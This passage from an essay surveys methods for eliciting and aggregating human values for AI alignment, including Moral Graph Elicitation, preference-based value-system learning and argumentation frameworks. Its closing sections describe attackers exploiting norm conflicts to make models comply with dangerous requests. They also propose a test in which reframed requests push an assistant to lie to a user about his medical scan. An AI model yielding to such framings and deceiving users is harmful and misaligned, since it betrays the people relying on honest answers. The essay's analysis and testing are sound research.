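| Format or subject | Concern something that is part of living well, and not only a means to it | "It earns money" fails, but "my colleagues can rely on me" could pass |
| Link to practice | Come from real choices, or from what a community accepts as a justification | Passes if the staff accept it as a reason, and don't just happen to behave that way |
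| Fitness | Stay useful across many situations, help people live together, or be something they can justify to each other | Probably fails, since exhausted staff make mistakes |
| Demonstrable improvement | Correct an error in an earlier value, or balance two that conflict | "Be reliable, and say early when I can't come" would improve on it |

These constraints differ in how much they can justify. A bad custom can easily pass the test of practice, because a whole workplace may accept it. The fitness test is more demanding when it asks whether people could reasonably reject a rule, which is Scanlon's standard of right and wrong. So a thick model supports a norm only as far as its built-in standard does, and someone has to defend that standard.

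### Moral Graph Elicitation

The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman set out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted to turn many people's values into a single target for training a language model. The process has four steps:

1. **Interview.** A participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. An interviewer program that runs on the language model GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If she replies with a slogan, the program asks about a time she lived by it, or about someone she admires, and what that person paid attention to.
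2. **Values card.** The program lists what she pays attention to and drops anything that is only a means. When someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, "open tonight" would go, and "intimate enough for a real conversation" would stay. She can correct the card, and the system merges cards that amount to the same value.
3. **Judgements of wisdom.** GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
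4. **Graph.** If most participants say yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one and labels it with the situation it applies to.

Suppose Mara is asked whether to work or visit an ill parent, and she first answers "Family comes first". Asked for an example, she remembers an afternoon when she put her phone away and her father talked about his childhood. She was watching for moments when he wanted to talk, and for signs that he was only pretending to be fine. A card that lists those two things gives an assistant much more guidance than the word "family" or a high score for care on Schwartz's questionnaire.

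Here, a person considers one value "wiser" than another in some situation if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other. The new value might make clear what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters.

To find the winning values, the method uses PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. An arrow from a highly ranked card counts for more than an arrow from a low one. Suppose participants judge "unhurried presence" wiser than both "reliability" and "loyalty", and "honesty about what I can give" wiser than "unhurried presence". With the usual settings, each card in this example gets one point plus 0.85 of the points of every card that leads to it:

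- Reliability and loyalty: 1 each
- Unhurried presence: 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7
- Honesty about what I can give: 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3

Honesty ranks first, although presence has more arrows and nobody compared honesty with reliability or loyalty. The method therefore assumes that "wiser than" carries over from one comparison to the next. The researchers found some support for this over a single step and say it needs more study.

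### What the trial found

The researchers tried the process with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three questions: what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, how to handle a 10-year-old who refuses to do homework, and what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% reached a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

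The researchers showed participants their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said theirs was in a fair position. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The process also scored higher on such questions than two online deliberations that the researchers ran for comparison and modelled on Anthropic's 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project.

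*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* also reports that relevant experience rose to the top without anyone naming experts in advance. Among women who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, it climbed in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and that value appeared in only 22% of 60 conversations. Participants also approved values from other questions about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The researchers conclude that the values apply to new situations, but the cards may simply be so agreeable that they seem to fit anywhere.

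A more serious weakness is that participants' judgements of wisdom may have been responses to persuasive stories, since GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain. A better test would present equally persuasive stories in both directions for the same two values. If people still agreed on the direction, the near absence of cycles would be much better evidence that they share a view about which value is wiser. The researchers acknowledge the risk of bias from the model and hope to replace the stories with changes that real users describe.

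The trial also included only Americans, and it measured what they thought of the graph, not how a model trained on it would treat them. The team was still preparing to train one when it published the results. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues used the same trial as their case study and described thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### Algorithms that learn how much people care about each value

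Another line of research keeps the usual data, in which people choose between pairs of options, but explains the choices by named values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, give each option e a score:

score(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

Each function A measures how well the option fits one value, and the researchers call the set of functions the "grounding". The weights w add up to 1 and represent how much a person cares about each value. The algorithm learns one grounding for everybody, sorts people into groups, and learns a set of weights for each group.

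The researchers tested the algorithm on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who had each made nine choices between two routes. In the version with three groups, about 262 people cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost. The time group had more than twice the usual share of business travellers, and the cost group had nearly twice the usual share of people on shopping trips. The algorithm had no information about why anyone was travelling, so the groups seem to reflect real differences between the travellers.

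However, the travellers never said what they meant by comfort. The researchers defined a more comfortable route as one with fewer changes and more frequent trains, and generated the comparisons for each value from their own definitions. The learned grounding matched these comparisons perfectly, which shows that the algorithm learned the researchers' definitions. In 28% of cases, their definition also didn't determine which route was more comfortable, so the algorithm could rank the routes in any way. When the researchers allowed only one group, the algorithm put nearly all the weight on comfort, and they suspect that it was exploiting this freedom. If so, "comfort" had partly become a name for whatever predicted people's choices. The three-group model was also less accurate, reproducing about 85% of choices, while an ordinary reward model that ignored values reproduced about 96%.

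We can apply the same formula to Mara. If w is the weight she puts on her career, the gap between the shift and the unpaid visit is 3w − 5(1 − w), or 8w − 5. Her ten picks implied a gap of 1.39, so w is about 0.80. Unlike a bare ranking, the formula can also predict how she would choose if family leave were paid. If she rates a paid visit 6 for her career and 8 for her family, the model predicts that she will pick the shift only 45% of the time, compared with 80% when the visit is unpaid.

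That prediction depends heavily on how the ratings are scaled. If Mara had rated everything out of 5, halving every number, the same picks would give a career weight of about 0.97 and a 60% chance that she picks the shift over the paid visit. The formula also assumes that the listed values explain all her choices. If she takes shifts because she fears her manager will punish refusals, the formula will overestimate how much she values her career.

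Two papers from 2026 apply this approach to sequences of actions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues simulate firefighters who weigh professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences. Their algorithm learns from each simulated firefighter's reports of which of two sequences it prefers overall and which better serves each value. The researchers assume that people in a society nearly agree on what their values mean, even if they weight them differently, and cite medicine as an example. The algorithm reproduced about 97% of each firefighter's choices on average. But the researchers had programmed the firefighters to combine values with fixed weights, so the result shows that the algorithm can recover such weights but doesn't show that people have them.

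Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly start from a given list of values, combine them with weights and test the method on simulations. They also evaluate actions by their consequences, so their model does not easily fit someone who thinks she must keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good.

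### Reasons are data too

Suppose Mara's assistant has her reasons, her values card and the votes of 500 people. All of this still only describes what people think. "Mara believes that her father's illness is a reason to visit him" describes Mara, just as "Mara prefers the visit" does. The definition of wisdom has the same limitation, because it depends on what a person considers wiser. A man who joins a cult may sincerely report that once he learned obedience, he no longer needed to think for himself, and that obedience showed him what he had been looking for all along. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* counts it as an advantage that the definition needs no final justification, but while this makes the judgements easier to collect, it doesn't make them correct.

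The best reply is that people can examine, challenge and revise reasons in a way they can't with rankings. Edelman and colleagues make this point about the dispute over free speech. A mathematician's vote that a theorem is true and her written proof both record what she thinks, but other people can check the proof, and if it is sound, they no longer have to take her word for the theorem. Similarly, if an assistant had only Mara's ranking of her options, it would have nothing to check. But if she says she should visit her father because he is ill and lonely, it can ask two questions that aren't about her opinions: whether he is ill and lonely, and whether that counts in favour of a visit.

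Suppose Mara instead says that she should take the shift because it will pay for her father's care. Someone could challenge this in several ways:

- **Is it true?** His insurance may already cover the care.
- **Does it support the choice?** Her pay may arrive after the bill is due.
- **Does she apply it consistently?** She may reject the same excuse when her brother uses it.
- **Is it important enough?** Her father may need her company more than better care.

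Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out some of this reasoning with formal tools. One is the abstract argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others. Take three arguments:

- **A:** Mara should take the shift, because it will pay for her father's care.
- **B:** His insurance already pays for it. (This attacks A.)
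- **C:** His insurance ends this month. (This attacks B.)

Nothing attacks C, so a program accepts it. C defeats B, so A stands. One version of the method would suit many moral dilemmas because it returns two acceptable sets of arguments, rather than a single verdict, when two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them.

But the program takes the arguments and the attacks as given. Someone still has to judge whether A is a good argument and whether B undermines it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people will ultimately have to evaluate theories of reasoning against human judgements as well. The comparison with mathematics also has limits, because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a step valid, while people disagree about many steps in ethics.

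The reply therefore shows that reasons are a better basis for justification than rankings, because they supply premises that somebody can test and then defend. But it doesn't show that every reason that survives testing is a good one, since Caligula's reasons for cruelty might survive too.

The value of the testing also depends on who takes part. Edelman and colleagues argue that in a framework of preferences, the abolition of slavery looks like an arbitrary change in taste, whereas general principles can explain why it was progress. They are right, but slaveholders also had elaborate reasons, drawn from scripture and economics, and a thick record of their values would have included all of them. Those reasons looked much weaker once people who had been enslaved, such as Frederick Douglass, could answer them in public. A system that learned only from slaveholders would have learned their reasons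 without hearing those answers.

### Every format builds in a theory of value

A sample interview from the trial shows how a format can leave out some of what a person says. A woman first said that abortion is murder and that the baby has a soul. When the interviewer asked about her own experience, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. Her final card, "Religious Adherence", was about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The value that others voted wisest in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth".

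Her first statement was about whether abortion kills someone. A card that lists what she pays attention to has no place for that claim, or for the opposing claim that a woman has a right to decide. Some of the agreement in the trial may therefore come from leaving out what people disagree about. However, participants who began with ideological statements were as satisfied as everyone else that the values on their cards expressed what they cared about. This is good evidence that the cards captured something important to them, but not that they captured everything important.

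The rule against mere means similarly affects Mara's case. "I need the money" may be her best reason for taking the shift, but it would not qualify as a value, so an assistant that kept only her card would lose that reason.

Edelman and colleagues reply that preference rankings aren't neutral either. Researchers could ask people to compare infinitely many pairs of options, so they have to choose a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, they might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping promises under pressure. They would choose those questions because they already have an idea of what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues think it is better to state such assumptions openly.

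This answers anyone who defends rankings because they seem to assume nothing. But it also means that the comparison with grammar understates how much a format can change what people say. English grammar allows both "abortion is murder" and "abortion is a right", while the values card turns both into something else. Using fixed weights also assumes from the start that Mara can compare her career with her family. A developer could reduce the problem by letting people add what the format leaves out. For instance, Mara could record her debt as a reason, and the woman in the interview could record a moral claim as a moral claim.

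### Can current models deliberate about reasons?

A record of reasons is useful only if the system can reason with it. Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that current training doesn't give language models this ability. He says that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless reinforces shallow behavioral dispositions without giving them a real capacity for normative deliberation. That capacity would let a model notice when its norms conflict and work out which should take priority. Attackers can exploit its absence by setting one norm against another, for example by presenting a dangerous request as something a helpful assistant could not refuse. Millière draws on moral psychology to argue that deliberation makes people more resistant to similar tactics, and says that models designed to reason before answering were still vulnerable.

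The argument shows that a model can have the right habits in ordinary cases without being able to handle a conflict. But giving in to manipulation doesn't prove that someone can't deliberate. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment, in 1963, 26 of 40 participants followed instructions to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. They could think about right and wrong, and many were visibly distressed, but they continued. A model might likewise be able to resolve a conflict between norms and still fail to do so under pressure.

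Part of Millière's description no longer fits well in 2026. The leading models can reason through long and difficult problems, so it is hard to argue that training produces only reflexes. Developers have also changed what they train for. Since late 2024, OpenAI has described training models to reason about its written safety policies before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. In its revised Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to use judgement where the rules don't settle what to do, and Anthropic does the same in its constitution. But these documents describe what the companies want their models to do, not necessarily what the models do. A model that reasons well about mathematics may still not rely on good reasoning when a user exploits a conflict between kindness and honesty.

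A developer could test this. Suppose Mara's father asks the family's assistant about his scan, after her brother has told it to say that all is well. The developer could rewrite the brother's request as a story, an emergency or an order from a doctor who doesn't exist. If the assistant begins to lie, it is responding to the wording, because the father's claim to an honest answer hasn't changed. The developer could then keep the brother's wording the same and have the father say he would rather not know. The assistant should then stop offering him the result. Passing both tests across many conflicts would be better evidence of deliberation than a well-written explanation. Models, like the people who defended photographs they hadn't chosen, can produce reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.
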